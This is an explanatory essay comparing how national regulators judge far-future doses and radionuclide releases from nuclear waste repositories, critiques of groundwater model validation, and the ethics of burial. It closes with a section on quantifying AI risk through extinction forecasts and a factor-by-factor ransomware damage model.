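The limit still rises nearly sevenfold on a single date. A calculated dose of 0.5 mSv a year would rule the repository out in year 9,900 but be acceptable in year 10,100, although nobody expects people to tolerate radiation better by then. The American standard departs from ICRP's recommendation to use the same constraint for the distant future as for the present. EPA defended the higher limit as an allowance for growing uncertainty. It does keep a regulator from rejecting a good site merely because the range of results has widened, but it is a crude way to deal with uncertainty because it gives the same allowance to a dose that analysts are fairly sure of.

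eCFR's *Individual-Protection Standard*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, still contained both limits in August 2026. It requires the Department of Energy to demonstrate "a reasonable expectation" that they will be met, which EPA defines as less than absolute proof. The later limit ends with the period of geologic stability, which the regulations put at a million years.

The regulations also define the person whose dose counts. This "reasonably maximally exposed individual" lives above the most contaminated part of the groundwater and drinks 2 litres a day from wells there. The person's diet and way of life are those of an average present-day resident of Amargosa Valley, a small farming town nearby, which the Department of Energy must determine by surveying residents. Because the regulations set this diet even for doses in the year 900,000, neither the developer nor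 an opponent can change it to suit their case.

Later doses, which had previously only informed the decision, could now prevent approval. NRC has not made a final decision under the stricter rule, because it suspended the licensing hearings in 2011 amid a political dispute over whether to continue the project. Its staff nevertheless concluded in 2014 that the proposed repository would meet the limits after closure. The Department of Energy had calculated a peak dose in the later period of about 0.02 mSv a year, a fiftieth of the limit.

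American regulators changed or proposed to change several related rules in 2026 without changing these limits. In July, NRC (2026) proposed updating its general radiation protection rules while keeping the existing dose limits for workers and the public. Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) describes a proposal for waste that is less radioactive, with graded compliance periods. NRC dropped a planned rule on security at geological repositories in February, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026).

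### Switzerland and Germany

Switzerland once had the simplest rule. Its regulator's 1993 guideline said that releases from expected processes must at no time cause a dose above 0.1 mSv a year. This followed the principle of equal protection strictly, since the limit never rose and a developer gained nothing by delaying a leak. But it also required developers to demonstrate compliance at times for which, according to the IAEA's advisers in 1994, assessments have little credibility.

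The Swiss guideline that replaced it in 2009, G03, keeps the limit of 0.1 mSv for every likely course of events and adds a risk limit of one in a million a year for unlikely ones. The developer has to show that the repository meets these criteria for up to a million years, which covers the whole period for which most specialists would defend a calculation. For later times, the regulator asks only for a range of possible consequences, which should not be significantly higher than natural exposure.

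Germany is still looking for a site, and its law calls for the one that offers the best possible safety for a million years. An ordinance of October 2020 sets the safety requirements for that whole period. If the repository evolves as expected, the additional dose may be at most in the range of 0.01 mSv a year, a hundredth of the American limit for the same dates. For unexpected but possible developments, the limit is 0.1 mSv a year.

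The German ordinance does not rest on doses alone. It also limits how much of the waste may escape from the main barriers in the expected case: no more than one part in a billion per year, and no more than one part in 10,000 over the whole million years. The second condition is the tighter one for a steady leak, because

10⁻⁹ a year × 1,000,000 years = 10⁻³

which is ten times too much. A repository could leak at the highest permitted yearly rate for only 100,000 years. Testing this takes models of the containers and the rock, but no assumptions about wells, crops or diets. If a design passes the dose test because an analyst has assumed a large river, the escape limits still apply.

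### Sweden and the United Kingdom

Sweden's regulator, SSM, limits risk instead of dose. Under the regulation it used to judge the Forsmark repository, the yearly risk of harm to a representative person in the most exposed group must not exceed one in a million. SSM converts doses with an older ICRP factor of 7.3% per sievert, so the corresponding dose is

10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.073 per Sv = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ Sv, or 0.014 mSv a year

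This is the figure of 14 µSv against which SKB compared its results.

The risk criterion stays the same for a million years, but SSM applies it less strictly at later times. For the first thousand years, the developer has to analyse the effects on people and the environment in detail, starting from today's conditions. After that, the developer analyses a set of possible ways the climate, the landscape and the repository could change. Up to about 100,000 years, roughly the length of an ice-age cycle, SSM still expects a quantitative comparison with the risk criterion. For later times, SSM's guidance to the regulation advises against a strict comparison because SSM does not consider it meaningful. The guidance suggests judging the repository by the calculated risk together with other indicators, such as the state of the barriers, the flow of radionuclides and their concentrations in the environment.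 The calculation should continue for as long as it can reveal ways to improve the design, up to a million years.

If the risk exceeds one in a million after 100,000 years, the developer should report the causes and describe what could be done about them. For example, if SKB had calculated a dose of 0.02 mSv a year from expected processes in year 50,000, the repository would have broken the criterion. If the same dose had occurred in year 500,000, SKB would have had to find out whether, say, a few wet deposition holes were responsible and whether rejecting such holes would help. SKB's comparison of rules for choosing holes, described earlier, is the kind of analysis needed to do this.

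The Swedish approach is close to how ICRP and the IAEA describe an indicator. One drawback is that a developer who has explained a high risk at length may expect the explanation to be enough. The guidance sets no level of risk in year 500,000 above which SSM would refuse a licence.

British regulators leave still more to judgement. The environment agencies' 2009 guidance on geological disposal sets a "risk guidance level" of one in a million a year for the time after the site leaves regulatory control. At the 6% per sievert that NDA uses, this corresponds to 0.017 mSv a year. The level is not a limit, so a developer whose estimate is higher can still argue that the risk is as low as reasonably achievable. The regulator then weighs the estimate with the rest of the safety case. The guidance also leaves the developer to propose and justify the period the assessment covers. In the 2016 assessment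 described earlier, NDA's analysts therefore decided how many hundred thousand years it was sensible to calculate.

Letting the developer choose the calculation period makes sense while Britain has no site, since stable clay may justify a longer calculation than fractured rock. It also gives the developer some influence over which dose peaks the regulator sees. The main protection against this is that the developer must justify the period, which depends on the regulator having the staff and confidence to disagree.

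### Finland's switch from doses to releases

Finland limits doses for the period in which it considers them calculable, and uses a different kind of limit after that. The 2018 version of STUK's *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste* requires that the dose to the representative person stay below 0.1 mSv a year in the expected course of events. The limit applies for as long as analysts can assess human exposure "with sufficient reliability", and for at least several thousand years. This dose is the average for a family or small village that lives off its own land near a small lake and a shallow well. Larger groups on a big lake or the coast may receive no more than 1 to 10% of that limit, depending on their size.

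For later times, the binding limits are the release ceilings described earlier. They range from 0.03 billion becquerels a year for long-lived radium, plutonium and similar alpha emitters to 100 billion for palladium-107, which does far less harm per becquerel. If a repository released 0.02 billion Bq of iodine-129 a year, 0.06 billion of chlorine-36 and 0.003 billion of radium-226, the sum would be

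0.02/0.1 + 0.06/0.3 + 0.003/0.03 = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5

and the repository would pass, because the sum is below one. The developer may average the releases, but over no more than 100 years, so it cannot make a short burst disappear by spreading it over millennia.

STUK still requires dose calculations for this later period. The calculations use stylised models of several possible landscapes, with people who eat and live as they do today, but the guide sets no dose limit for the results. Finland thus does what EPA wanted to do in 2001, except that a Finnish developer must also meet the release limits. A leak that starts after 20,000 years counts in full toward those limits.

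The release limits do not guarantee low doses. If a repository released only iodine-129, right at the limit of 0.1 billion Bq a year, and the leak spread over the landscape at Forsmark, the dose would be 6 mSv a year by SKB's conversion factor. If the whole leak reached the worst place, the dose would be 65 mSv a year. The factors for Olkiluoto will differ, and nobody expects Posiva's repository to leak nearly that much. But the example shows why STUK wants to see the doses even though they are not binding. They reveal when a permitted release would end up in a small area that people might farm.

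The rules for unlikely events are looser. The developer has to consider rock movements that break containers, a well drilled at the site, and a borehole that hits the waste no earlier than 200 years after closure. It estimates the probability and dose for each event where it can, and otherwise describes the event's importance in words. Other arguments, such as comparisons with natural deposits and tests with missing barriers, count for more the further ahead the assessment goes, and beyond a million years the safety case can rest mainly on them.

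Finland is rewriting these rules. The parliamentary committee report *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (Eduskunta, 2026) covers a new Nuclear Energy Act, intended to apply from January 2027. Under the bill, the licence would no longer deal with technical safety in detail, and STUK and the ministry would handle it separately. STUK's *Plan for environmental assessment of regulations issued under the Nuclear Energy Act* (2025) includes 23 planned regulations, one of them on long-term safety after disposal, while a government decree would set the dose constraints. STUK wants less detailed rules but the same required level of safety.

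The six countries' rules for the distant future can be sorted by what happens when a developer calculates too high a value for the expected course of events:

| Country | Figure for the distant future | Period | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Yucca Mountain) | 1 mSv a year | From 10,000 to 1 million years | Forbids the repository |
| Switzerland | 0.1 mSv a year | Up to 1 million years | Forbids the repository |
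| Germany | About 0.01 mSv a year | Up to 1 million years | Forbids the repository |
| Finland, releases | A limit for each radionuclide | After several thousand years | Forbids the repository |
| Sweden | Risk of 1 in a million a year (0.014 mSv) | From about 100,000 to 1 million years | Calls for an explanation |
| United Kingdom | Risk of 1 in a million a year (0.017 mSv) | Justified by the developer | Calls for an explanation, which the regulator weighs |
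| Finland, doses | None | After several thousand years | Informs judgement |

Sweden, Britain and the United States each combine a strict number with a weak legal effect or a generous number with a strong one, but Germany combines the lowest dose with a binding rule. Germany could do this partly because it set its requirements before there was a site, whereas EPA was writing a standard for a mountain that the government had already picked. The doses are also calculated for different people. The American dose is for an average resident of one desert town, and the Finnish limit of 0.1 mSv is for a village with a lake. So a repository that met the German figure would not necessarily be a hundred times safer than one that just met the American figure.

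### The licence for Onkalo

Posiva's Onkalo repository at Olkiluoto is the first for spent fuel to go through one of these systems as far as an operating licence. Posiva applied in December 2021, and the ministry asked STUK for its opinion by the end of 2023. When the ministry extended the deadline again in 2025, STUK had found uncertainties in the safety case whose long-term effects still needed analysis, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*. The review took until August 2026.

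STUK then concluded that the facility meets the safety requirements of the Nuclear Energy Act and the decree under it. Because the decree contains both the dose limit and the basis for the release limits, this means STUK found that Posiva satisfies those limits. However, World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) reports no dose in STUK's explanation of its decision. STUK said it had examined how the repository and its surroundings would develop over very long periods, and how the barriers prevent and slow the release of radionuclides. It also judged whether Posiva's organisation was ready to run the facility. STUK's director general, Petteri Tiippana, based the conclusion on an "overall assessment".

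This fits a system in which far-future doses are not binding, but it does not show how much weight the reviewers gave them. A low calculated dose may have reassured them a great deal, or they may have relied almost wholly on evidence about copper, clay and rock. The long delay suggests at least that a result below the limits was not enough while STUK doubted the analysis behind it.

Posiva's licence requires it to submit an updated long-term safety justification within ten years, as World Nuclear News reported in October. The company plans to bury about 3,300 containers by the 2120s, at a rate of at most 60 a year. Even if it started at full speed on the day of the licence, it could bury only 600 containers, or 18% of the total, before the update was due. STUK's guide also requires that the operator be able to retrieve containers for safety reasons while the repository is running. If better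 data on the rock or the clay raised the calculated releases, Posiva could still change the design for most of the fuel and retrieve the rest. This would no longer be practical after the tunnels were sealed and the site closed, so the calculations have the most influence during the century of operation, when hardly anyone expects a leak.

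## Objections to reading the dose as an indicator

Posiva can revise its calculations while its tunnels are open, but nobody will compare its figures for the year 100,000 with the doses people receive then. Critics of repository models distrust such figures for several reasons. If a figure isn't a prediction, nobody can be held responsible for its accuracy. The model may leave out the most important process. A developer can cite the figure when it is low and dismiss it when it is high. Calling the dose an indicator can also draw attention away from people who may fall ill.

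### Who answers for the number

If a forecaster keeps giving a 90% chance of rain and the days stay dry, people stop listening. An analyst who calculates a dose of 0.02 mSv a year for the year 500,000 can't lose credibility this way, and calling the figure an indicator seems to formally excuse the analyst from being judged by the outcome.

The best reply is that a calculated dose depends on many inputs, most of which can be tested now. These include the corrosion rate of the container, the rate at which the fuel dissolves and the speed of the groundwater. If measurements show that the water moves ten times faster than the developer assumed, we know the developer is wrong without having to wait until the year 500,000.

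Reactor safety offers a good example. The American study WASH-1400 estimated the risk of severe reactor accidents, which are too rare to count. But it also estimated how often particular safety systems would fail, and those failures are common enough to count. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1993), in *Burying Uncertainty*, a philosopher's book-length case against geological disposal, reports that Dutch researchers compared seven of these estimates with operating records. The study's experts had given each estimate a band that should have contained the true value with 90% probability. All seven observed values fell outside their bands. If the bands had been right and the errors independent, the chance of this would have been

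0.1⁷ = 10⁻⁷

or one in ten million. The errors were probably not independent, because the same experts used similar methods throughout. Even so, the comparison showed that they had been far too sure of themselves, without anyone waiting for a meltdown.

Forecasts for waste sites have failed such checks too. At Maxey Flats in Kentucky, workers buried low-level waste containing plutonium in shale, without containers. According to Shrader-Frechette, officials said that the plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but it was two miles off the site less than ten years after the facility opened. She puts the error at six orders of magnitude, but the distances and times she gives imply nearly nine. Half an inch in 24,000 years is about 0.00002 inches a year, while two miles in ten years is about 13,000 inches a year, roughly 600 million times faster. The forecasters had done a few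 well and pumping tests and knew too little about the fractures in the rock. Forecasts for a deep repository with copper containers might go wrong for the same reason, though the size of the Maxey Flats error does not apply to them.

Formal groundwater models have also predicted poorly. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) cites a review of five "post-audits", in which hydrologists compared an old forecast with what had happened since. None of the five models had predicted accurately. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the groundwater system or conditions had changed in a way they did not foresee. In several cases they had fitted the model to records too short to show the range of natural conditions. Five cases are few, but these forecasts covered decades at most, while a repository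 model has to cover hundreds of thousands of years.

Evidence to check the models over such long periods has to come from nature, such as the heavy hydrogen and oxygen in the water of the Opalinus Clay, described earlier. The models assumed diffusion alone and could have failed this test, since flowing water would probably have left a different pattern. But they allowed a fourfold range in time, which made a fit somewhat easier. The test also concerned natural substances in undisturbed clay, whereas a repository would contain plutonium next to a tunnel warmed by the waste. Oreskes and colleagues count natural analogues (natural systems that resemble part of a repository) as confirmation of a model. Each success makes the model more probable, and varied successes help more than repeated ones, but none proves it.

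### Chlorine-36 at Yucca Mountain

The reply that the parts can be tested also depends on tests giving clear answers. At Yucca Mountain, three groups spent years studying how fast water moves down through the rock and did not settle the question.

The researchers used chlorine-36 as a tracer. Cosmic rays constantly produce a little of it, and nuclear weapons tests added a large pulse in the 1950s and early 1960s, which rain carried into the ground. If the pulse had reached the depth of the planned repository, some water had got there in about fifty years. They rinsed salts out of rock samples and measured the ratio of chlorine-36 to all chlorine. They took a ratio above 1,250 × 10⁻¹⁵ as a sign of the bomb pulse.

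Scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory found such ratios in 37 of 288 samples (13%) from the walls of an exploratory tunnel, 200 to 300 metres below the surface. The laboratory's *Chlorine-36 investigations of groundwater infiltration in the Exploratory Studies Facility* put the travel time at less than 40 years. Even if it took 50 years, the water would have descended 4 to 6 metres a year on average. This percentage does not measure how much of the water moves this fast, because the team took many samples at faults and fractures, where fast flow was most likely.

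The finding threatened a basic assumption about the site, so the Department of Energy asked for an independent check. U.S. Geological Survey scientists drilled 50 new boreholes across two of the zones where Los Alamos had found high ratios (*Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, 2006). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did the measurements. In the first round, vigorous rinsing ground up the rock and released old chlorine from inside it, which would have diluted any bomb pulse, so the team switched to soaking the samples gently for an hour. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, later took its own samples.

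| Laboratory | Samples | Ratio of chlorine-36 to all chlorine (× 10⁻¹⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1990s | 288 from tunnel walls | Above 1,250 in 37 samples |
| Geological Survey and Livermore | 34 from new boreholes around the Sundance fault | 137 to 615 |
| Geological Survey and Livermore | 6 from a side tunnel at the same fault | 226 to 717 |
| Los Alamos, repeat study | 7 from the same side tunnel | 1,016 to 8,558 |
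| University of Nevada | 7 from four places in the tunnel | Above 1,250 in 1 sample |

The results from the side tunnel are the most puzzling, because both groups used drill core from the same place and their ranges don't overlap. The difference probably came from how the samples were handled rather than from the measuring instruments, since the two laboratories' results agreed when they processed liquid that the Geological Survey had prepared. During handling, old chlorine from the rock can lower the ratio and contamination can raise it.

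Both sides also measured tritium, which weapons tests had released too. The Geological Survey treated water as modern above 2.0 tritium units and Los Alamos above 1.4. Some water near known faults was modern by either threshold, but modern water was found in more places using the lower one. So the dispute was partly about how common fast routes were, not whether any existed.

The university team was supposed to find out why the results conflicted. *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon* (Cizdziel, 2006) reports that contamination spoiled the team's early measurements until the team moved to another building. One of its seven good samples measured 1,590, with an uncertainty of 80, and another from the same fault measured 1,160. There was no time to repeat the work. Most of the older samples had been used up, and rodents had infested a trailer holding others,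 which someone then sprayed with chlorine bleach. Cizdziel concluded that he could not tell from his few results which side was right.

According to the Las Vegas Sun's *UNLV scientists asked to study Yucca radioactivity*, Department of Energy officials said their design work would meanwhile compensate for fast-moving water. This is a fair response, because if the containers can withstand fast-moving water, the dose depends less on who was right about chlorine-36. But it then depends more on how the containers corrode, which needs separate tests.

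Someone can be held to account for parts of a calculated dose, provided that the developer pays for tests, keeps spare samples and agrees with its critics beforehand on which results would count against the calculation. These steps cannot make anyone accountable for the total dose, because it also depends on how the parts act together over a period that no test covers.

### Models that fit and are still wrong

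Even if every tested part is right, the model may omit something nobody thought to test. The hydrologists Leonard Konikow and John Bredehoeft made this case in *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992), using models of an aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and a valley in California. Modellers calibrate a groundwater model by adjusting its uncertain inputs until it reproduces the measurements. Konikow and Bredehoeft showed that different sets of inputs can fit equally well, and called validation "a futile objective".

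Darcy's law, the basic equation of groundwater flow, shows how this can happen:

q = K × i

Here q is the flow of water through each square metre of rock, K is how easily the rock lets water through, and i is the slope that drives the flow. Water levels in wells give i, which is q divided by K, but not q or K separately. Suppose the slope is 0.01. A model with K = 10 metres a year and q = 0.1 and a model with K = 100 and q = 1 both fit the water levels perfectly, so the levels cannot show which is right. If the rocks are equally porous, radioactivity that moves with the water arrives ten times sooner in the second model. It is also diluted in ten times as much water, so a steady leak of long-lived iodine gives a tenth of the dose from well water.

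In its 1993 *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04*, the U.S. Geological Survey told staff to adopt the terms that Konikow and Bredehoeft preferred, such as "history matching", and added that new terms would not change how much confidence a model deserved. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) explained in a follow-up, *Ground-water models*, that they objected to "valid" mainly because the public would take it to mean "correct".

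Oreskes and colleagues put the argument in logical form. A correct model's results will match the data, but a match does not prove the model correct, because a wrong model can match too, sometimes because two errors cancel out. They also warned that errors too small to notice in the historical record can become large in a long forecast. For example, an error that compounds at 0.01% a year grows to 0.5% after 50 years and to a factor of about 22,000 after 100,000 years.

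Bredehoeft later focused on the conceptual model, the analyst's basic picture of a site, such as whether water seeps through pores or runs down cracks. In *From Models to Performance Assessment* (2003), he pointed out that analysts can often calibrate a model well even when this picture is wrong. Bredehoeft's *The conceptualization model problem* (2005) estimates, from limited evidence, that new data overturn the picture altogether in 20–30% of model analyses. He saw no ready remedy, but advised collecting as much data as feasible by several methods. The bomb pulse at Yucca Mountain would have been such a surprise.

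A surprise rate of that size would matter a great deal for the doses. Suppose an analyst runs a model thousands of times with different inputs and gets an average dose of 0.001 mSv a year. If there is a 25% chance that the conceptual model is wrong, and the dose would then be 0.1 mSv, the overall average is

0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.1 ≈ 0.026 mSv a year

which is 26 times the reported average. More runs of the same model would never reveal the difference.

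*On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) recounts how Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues replied to Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992. De Marsily's group argued that groundwater models rest on the conservation of mass, which nobody seriously doubts, and on Darcy's law, which holds in nearly all cases. In their view, the geometry of the rock and the values of the inputs remain uncertain, but modellers can test these by predicting data not used for calibration. Each success justifies more confidence, though never certainty. Konikow and Bredehoeft still rejected the word "validation", but they agreed that going back to old forecasts was useful.

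De Marsily's group was right that testing models against a second set of data is worthwhile, but these tests are often less independent than they look. Oreskes and colleagues observed that the models almost always need further adjustment at this stage. The second set then becomes part of the calibration. The geometry also matters, because it includes the cracks that might let water through.

In the dialogue *Performance assessments of nuclear waste repositories* (1999), the specialists Rodney Ewing, Martin Tierney, Leonard Konikow and Rob Rechard debated the value of modelling a whole repository. Two "skeptics" accepted that such modelling helps to organise research, but thought that doubts about the conceptual model could be so great that the results hold only for short periods, which defeats the purpose of modelling long-term disposal. Two "proponents" answered that an assessment is engineering,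 which uses existing science to support a decision and does not try to discover anything new about nature. They argued that simple, scientifically acceptable models can give regulators useful and objective information. The four agreed that the value of an assessment lies between these views and depends on how well people know the site and how far ahead they extrapolate.

The proponents' answer suits the indicator reading, since engineers often make good choices with models they know to be crude. But the indicator reading does not solve the problem of omissions. The model no longer has to predict the dose that people will receive, but it must still include whatever makes one design leak more than another. A model that leaves out a kind of corrosion that attacks steel but not copper may rank a steel container above a copper one, and calling the doses indicators would not improve the ranking.

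Andréassian recommends judging a model's explanatory power separately from its predictive power. An indicator needs the right mechanisms, even if it doesn't predict the far future accurately. Developers can test the mechanisms by building rival models and checking whether the conclusion still holds. SKB did this in its calculation with 6,000 failed containers, where two other models of the fractures raised the peak dose by at most about 60%. According to *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research*, groundwater modellers rarely test even one hypothesis this way.

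Ewing said in the University of Michigan's *Expert suggests way of assessing safety of nuclear waste disposal site* that the overall calculation should not be the only criterion for safety, and that regulators should also evaluate independent barriers one by one. He stressed that he was not calling Yucca Mountain unsafe. If one barrier fails for a reason that nobody modelled, the others may still hold. No method can rule out an omission that defeats all of them, so the reliability of a low calculated dose depends on how thoroughly analysts searched for processes that might raise it.

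### Proof when low, only an indicator when high

Suppose a developer calculates a dose of 0.05 mSv a year and says the repository meets the constraint of 0.3 mSv. A revised model then gives 0.5 mSv, and the developer says that such figures are only indicators and that nobody knows what people will eat. Each statement is defensible on its own, but together they mean that the calculation can only count in the project's favour.

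The wording of the rules allows this, since the IAEA lets a regulator accept a dose above the constraint when the excess may come from uncertainty. The way people talk about validating models makes it easier. Oreskes and colleagues found that one group working on Yucca Mountain had defined the first step of validation as developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance, although testing a model should leave open whether the site complies.

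In 1992 the Department of Energy published an evaluation of whether Yucca Mountain was suitable and admitted that subjective judgement had played a significant part. Shrader-Frechette reports that one outside reviewer, J. H. Bell, asked why the answer could not then just as well have been "unsuitable", and that another reviewer, W. J. Arabasz, signed a statement denying that the final evaluation was unbiased and objective.

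The chlorine-36 dispute raises a similar worry about selective checking. The Department ordered a second study because the first had found fast-moving water. Checking a surprising result is good practice, but if a developer rechecks only the results it dislikes, errors in its favour stay in the model. The record does not show what the Department would have done if Los Alamos had found no bomb pulse.

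Probability theory shows exactly what is wrong with one-sided use. Let S be the statement that the repository protects people well. Before the calculation, a regulator's confidence in S has to equal the average of the confidence it would have after each possible result:

P(S) = P(S | low) × P(low) + P(S | high) × P(high)

Suppose the regulator is 70% confident in S and thinks there is an 80% chance of a low dose. If a low dose would raise its confidence to 75%, a high dose must lower it to 50%, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70. The two changes can differ in size, but if a high dose would leave its confidence at 70%, a low dose must do the same. The regulator therefore can't count a low dose as evidence for S unless it would count a high dose as evidence against S.

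A regulator could turn this into a rule by fixing the allowance for uncertainty before seeing any doses and applying it in both directions. Suppose it decides that unknowable habits and landscapes make any far-future dose uncertain by a factor of 10 either way. With a constraint of 0.3 mSv a year, a design would clearly pass below 0.03 mSv and clearly fail above 3 mSv. Between these values, the regulator could not decide from the dose and would have to rely on other evidence. The developer above could not excuse its 0.5 mSv and also take credit for its 0.05 mSv, because both lie in the undecided range.

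Such a rule would also discourage poor site studies. A developer that knew little about its rock would need a wider allowance, say a factor of 100, which would make failure less likely but would also lower the threshold for a clear pass to 0.003 mSv. SKB's central result for corrosion is almost 80 times below the Swedish yardstick, and the peak dose that the Department of Energy calculated for Yucca Mountain after 10,000 years is 50 times below the American limit. Both would clearly pass with a factor of 10 but not with a factor of 100.

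Somebody still has to choose the factor. Oreskes and colleagues discuss a proposal to relax a performance criterion if nobody can predict the quantity accurately enough to apply it, and they ask who would decide what was plausible and acceptable. The best safeguard is for the regulator to choose the factor before anyone knows which value helps the developer, and to publish its reasons and every later change.

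Binding limits like those in Germany and Switzerland are a cruder remedy for one-sided use of dose estimates, because a developer cannot dismiss an estimate that rules the repository out. Sweden's rules for the period after 100,000 years leave more room for one-sided use because they require only an explanation.

### The people who may be harmed

Such a rule would make the number fairer as evidence, but it would not help anyone who drank contaminated water. Shrader-Frechette argues that permanent disposal is unjust even if the analysts are honest. The present generation gets most of the benefit of nuclear electricity. Because the containers are meant to hold for a long time, most of the leakage will reach people who got little of that benefit. They cannot consent, and nobody can compensate them for a fatal cancer. She concludes that disposal uses them as a means to other people's ends.

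She also asks whether a society should try harder to avoid rejecting a safe repository or accepting a harmful one. In pure science, researchers usually take most care not to report an effect that isn't there, which here would mean calling a safe repository harmful. Shrader-Frechette thinks public decisions about serious hazards should reverse this priority, because protecting people from harm matters more than providing them with benefits, and because the people at risk know less and have fewer means to defend themselves. She would therefore keep the waste in monitored storage above ground for about a century, with the host community's consent, while research on repositories continues.

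She considers the reply that future people benefit too, for instance because nuclear power saved fossil fuels and reduced global warming. She answers that even a worthwhile total benefit does not justify dividing the risk unfairly. This is persuasive within its scope, since a cooler climate for the rest of the world doesn't help a village that drinks from a contaminated well.

Her case for storage is weaker, because most of the accidents she cites happened at sites more like a store than a deep repository. At Hanford in Washington State, over 500,000 gallons of highly radioactive waste leaked into the soil. She concedes that such monitored sites were not designed to isolate waste as well as possible. She also cites American government warnings that nobody can count on institutions to guard waste for more than a hundred years. That fits a plan for one century of storage, but people in the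 next century would then have to rebuild the stores or bury the waste themselves, which they won't have consented to either.

The comparison of mistakes has the same difficulty. Rejecting a repository means choosing storage, which people can also wrongly believe to be safe. Whether caution favours burial or delay depends on which option must be shown to be safe first. Shrader-Frechette replies that burial lowers the risk of terrorism but raises the risk of leakage. She also notes that most countries were storing their waste in 1993, which suggested to her that nobody knew burial to be safer. But countries also store spent fuel while it cools and while they look for a site, and Finland has since licensed a repository.

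Posiva must keep its containers retrievable during operation, which puts part of her proposal into practice and gives people about a century to change their minds. After closure, her objection applies in full, because later generations will bear a risk that they did not choose and cannot easily undo.

The indicator reading does not answer this objection, and it can make things worse if people take "not a measure of harm" to mean "no harm". ICRP does not mean that; it doubts only whether anyone can count the illnesses. A developer can avoid the misunderstanding by also stating what the dose would do to people like those alive today. If a village of 100 people received the full 0.3 mSv a year for 10,000 years, the expected number of serious cases would be

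100 × 0.0003 Sv × 0.05 per Sv × 10,000 = 15

At SKB's central estimate for corrosion, 0.18 µSv a year, it would be about 0.01.

Such totals need as much checking as doses do. Shrader-Frechette quotes a government estimate that leaks could cause about 12 cancers per century at each existing waste site, and says that cancer deaths over 10,000 years could reach the hundreds of thousands per site. But at 12 per century, the total over 10,000 years is 1,200 cancers. A regulator who accepts a leak of that size should still have to say that it could give 1,200 people cancer, as well as stating the dose in millisieverts.

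## How AI risk is put into numbers

Some researchers estimate AI risk by asking people for the probability of an event, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100. They treat the answer as a literal prediction that later events can confirm or refute. Others build a scenario model of one kind of harm. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds with AI's help, and the damage from each success.

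### Forecasts of extinction

Some of the best-known forecasts of AI risk come from a tournament on threats to humanity's survival that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included specialists in those threats and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. They debated each other and could revise their forecasts. The final median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

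By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these were short-term questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, though both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Their record so far therefore doesn't show which group's estimate of extinction risk to prefer.

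Waiting until 2100 would hardly help. The specialists gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving AI and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%, so survival would shift the odds in favour of the superforecasters' figure by a factor of only

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

A forecast of human extinction from AI has the form of a prediction, but outcomes can barely test it, because nobody would be left to check the forecast if extinction occurred.

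Forecasts with nearer dates are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public of when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) will arrive. It also reports their forecasts of near-term progress on a benchmark that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, and actual results will soon show whether these were right.

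### A ransomware model, factor by factor

Scenario models usually deal with smaller and more frequent harms, so some of their inputs can come from records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models from SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. The example worked out in full is a ransomware attack, in which a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software. The group copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money to unlock the files and keep the copies secret.

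Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly damage if the attackers got no useful help from AI. From reports on ransomware gangs, they put the number of affiliates, who carry out attacks with software supplied by others, at about 700. They judged that 200 of these were groups of the right size and skill. They then assumed that 40% of the groups go after firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw:

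200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9

They rounded this to 10 groups and gave a range of 1 to 40.

The model uses 200 attempted attacks per group per year, with a range of 75 to 500. This figure is based on three rough estimates: 150 from the hours of work involved, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay together. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the model's own result is 6.4%. At that rate, they would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range.

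The 6.4% comes from nine steps, all of which have to succeed. Each probability assumes that the attackers have managed the step before.

| Step | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through the software flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run their own code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find their way around the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
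| Gather valuable data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Stay in contact with the infected machines | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files and block recovery | 80% | 60–90% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% | |

Small errors compound quickly when estimates are multiplied together. If each of the nine best guesses were 10% too high, the result would be too high by a factor of 1.1⁹, or about 2.4.

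The last factor is damage. Firms that pay a ransom pay about $550,000 on average, but only about 30% pay, so the average ransom per successful attack is $165,000. Recovery costs about $650,000 more. The total for this kind of attack is then

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

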